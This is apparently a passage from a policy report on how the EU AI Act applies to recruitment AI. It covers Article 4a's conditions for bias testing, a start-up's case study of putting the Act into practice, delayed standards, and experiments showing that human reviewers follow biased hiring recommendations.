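The original Act made an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. It permits them to test but does not oblige them to. The Commission had proposed to relax the requirement that the data be strictly necessary, but the legislators kept it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). An organisation that relies on the exception must meet all of these conditions:

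- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised staff can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
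- Its records explain why it strictly needed these data and could not have used others.

The data scientist has to decide whether synthetic data would be good enough. If not, she must record why, for example because synthetic interviews like Eightfold's can't reveal problems with accents.

She also has to decide when the bias has been "corrected". If she deletes the data after the first repair, she can't check later whether the repair has lasted without asking new applicants for the same data. She can still keep the totals for each group, which don't identify anyone if the groups are large enough.

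Article 4a's ban on access by others could make independent audits harder. Read literally, it would stop a vendor from sending an outside auditor records of applicants' ethnicity, which companies in New York do. The vendor could instead run the auditor's tests itself and return only the totals, as Amsterdam did for journalists, but the auditor would have to trust those totals. Applicants can also refuse to state their ethnicity, as many do in New York.

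### A start-up works through the Act

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes how a start-up turned the EU AI Act into development work. Researchers seldom get to watch this process, but these two had access because Jarvers is the company's AI governance officer. The company makes software that supports training and work in industry, and has about ten people in development and related roles. None of its products is high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones were.

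Jarvers started from the legal text, including Articles 9 to 15 and the annex on technical documentation. Earlier work with legal scholars had helped resolve unclear passages. Jarvers drew up a list of 14 requirements under six headings, and Jarvers and the company's chief technology officer then adapted it to the company's work. The list left out duties that mainly concerned company leaders or outside inspectors.

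In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner met for 90 minutes, the most time the company's leaders would spare. They split into three groups, each with two of the headings. Each group wrote down what the company already did and proposed what to do next. Everyone then discussed where to place the proposals on a chart of impact against effort.

Transparency and human oversight were rated as high impact and low effort. Performance evaluation, which included logging, was also rated as high impact but needed more effort. Technical documentation, data governance and risk management were placed in a category called "Money Pit", for tasks with low impact and high effort.

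This result is awkward because risk management and data governance are the duties that make a provider look for bias. But the developers built on other companies' models and couldn't tell what the data rules required of them. They already dealt with risks when they tested and reviewed code, and thought a formal process would mainly serve auditors. So the result doesn't mean they were indifferent to bias. A team that sells hiring software might rank these duties higher. Still, a team can easily leave bias out of such a plan. None of the actions listed for the 14 requirements was to compare results between groups of people.

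The researchers and the chief technology officer turned the proposals into a 12-month plan, and the tasks went into the system the developers already used to organise their work. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos describe what happened in the first eight weeks to three of the tasks, each of which illustrates a different reaction to the law.

| Reaction | Task | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Install software that logs what the AI does | 32 | Developers can trace errors; the logging duty is partly met |
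| Already done | Check that users know they are dealing with AI | 2 | The chatbot's name, icon and opening message were enough |
| Paperwork | Draw diagrams of the system's structure | 8 | The documentation duty is partly met; developers saw "negligible" other value |

The developers wanted the logging software anyway, because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete. When a technical problem delayed the work on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer deadline was close. The finished logs identify the customer's organisation but not the individual user. This would be a serious weakness in a recruitment tool, because an employer could not tell which of its reviewers accepted every recommendation. But logging individuals might conflict with their privacy.

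Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with a requirement when they think it helps users or themselves, and risk treating it as box-ticking when it seems to help only inspectors. If they are right, the way a data scientist presents a bias test matters. Colleagues may see a request for "bias documentation" as another form to fill in, but if they learn that the ranking puts capable women too low, they may see a fault in their product.

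After the workshop, one participant saw governance as "less like a necessary evil". But seven of the eight participants agreed that it competed with product quality for time and resources, a complaint also found in the wider studies of industry staff. The favourable comments deserve some caution because participants put their names on the surveys and knew a colleague was running the study. An outside researcher helped lead the workshop, and Papakyriakopoulos has no connection with the company, but the study had no comparison team.

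The study's three tasks took about 42 hours in a very small team, and two of them met the legal requirement only in part. This record of the work involved is the more useful part of the study, because one willing start-up with no high-risk product isn't enough to predict how other companies will respond or to tell whether workshops like this make AI systems fairer.

### Late standards and what a certificate proves

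Some of the start-up's difficulties came from the EU. The Act provides for a simplified technical documentation form for small companies, but the EU had still not published it 20 months after the Act became law. The team had to either wait or write documents that it might later have to redo.

European standards bodies are also late with the harmonised standards, meant to translate the Act into technical specifications. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. They asked the Commission to have the necessary support ready "in due time", but set no date for the standards. The Commission's guidance on monitoring products after sale is due by 2 September 2027, which would leave recruitment vendors three months to use it. Until the standards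 arrive, each vendor has to decide for itself what counts as representative data or an adequate bias check.

Some companies obtain a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate confirms that an organisation has processes for governing AI, but not that a particular product meets the Act's requirements, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the EU's harmonised standards. Suppose two vendors each have a sound procedure for reviewing bias tests, but women's impact ratio is 0.95 with one vendor's tool and 0.60 with the other's. Both vendors could hold the certificate, so an employer choosing between them would need to see the test results.

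Although the start-up held this certificate before the workshop, one participant said afterwards that he or she hadn't realised how much the team's interests had in common with the law.

### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

The start-up found human oversight easy partly because its developers had already designed the product for people to review the AI's work. Oversight is harder in recruitment, where a reviewer may have hundreds of applications to read. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable reviewers to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output and overrule it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A vendor might try to meet this last requirement with a warning at the top of the screen.

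In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased hiring recommendation or follow it. The 528 participants chose candidates for 16 jobs, according to the news site HR Dive. Each participant completed four rounds, choosing three of five candidates to interview each time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Four of the five were equally qualified. Names and details such as membership of an Asian student union indicated the men's race. The first round had no AI recommendation, and the others had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones.

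Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendation or a neutral one. When the recommendation was biased, their choices closely followed it, whether it favoured White or non-White candidates. *BiasLab* (2026), a separate study of bias in language models, reports that the participants selected the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor were sometimes influenced by them, so a warning on the screen may not be enough.

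The experiment has limits as a test of real recruiters. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the researchers simulated the AI and used AI-written résumés to control the amount of bias. Because the qualified candidates were equally good, a participant could also reasonably let the recommendation break the tie. No single choice was a mistake, and the discrimination appeared only when the researchers added up many choices. A recruiter who reviews applications one at a time would likewise need to see the totals for each group to notice the bias.

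Professionals do not seem to overrule AI recommendations more often when the AI is biased. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany fair or biased AI recommendations for hiring or lending decisions. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

Evidence from a Danish job portal is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer. The candidates recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, so the recruiters corrected some of the imbalance. They did slightly better, at 0.813, when they searched without the recommendations. The searches they made after looking at the recommendations may have been the fairest. Unlike the laboratory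 participants, these recruiters could look beyond the list in front of them, which may explain part of the difference. A vendor could make wider searching easier by putting a search box next to the ranking.

An employer can't tell whether its reviewers reduce bias from how often they overrule the tool. Suppose the tool advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women, and two reviewers each overrule it in 10% of cases. The first overturns 20 rejections of women, so 60 people from each group advance. The second overturns 20 rejections of men, so 80 men and 40 women advance and the impact ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.50.

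The employer therefore has to compare selection rates before and after the review. It needs logs of the tool's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and each applicant's group. Article 4a now allows the employer to use data on ethnicity for this purpose if it meets the conditions. A vendor that lists human review as its remedy for bias should run the same comparison on deliberately biased rankings before it sells the tool, to find out how much of the bias reviewers remove.
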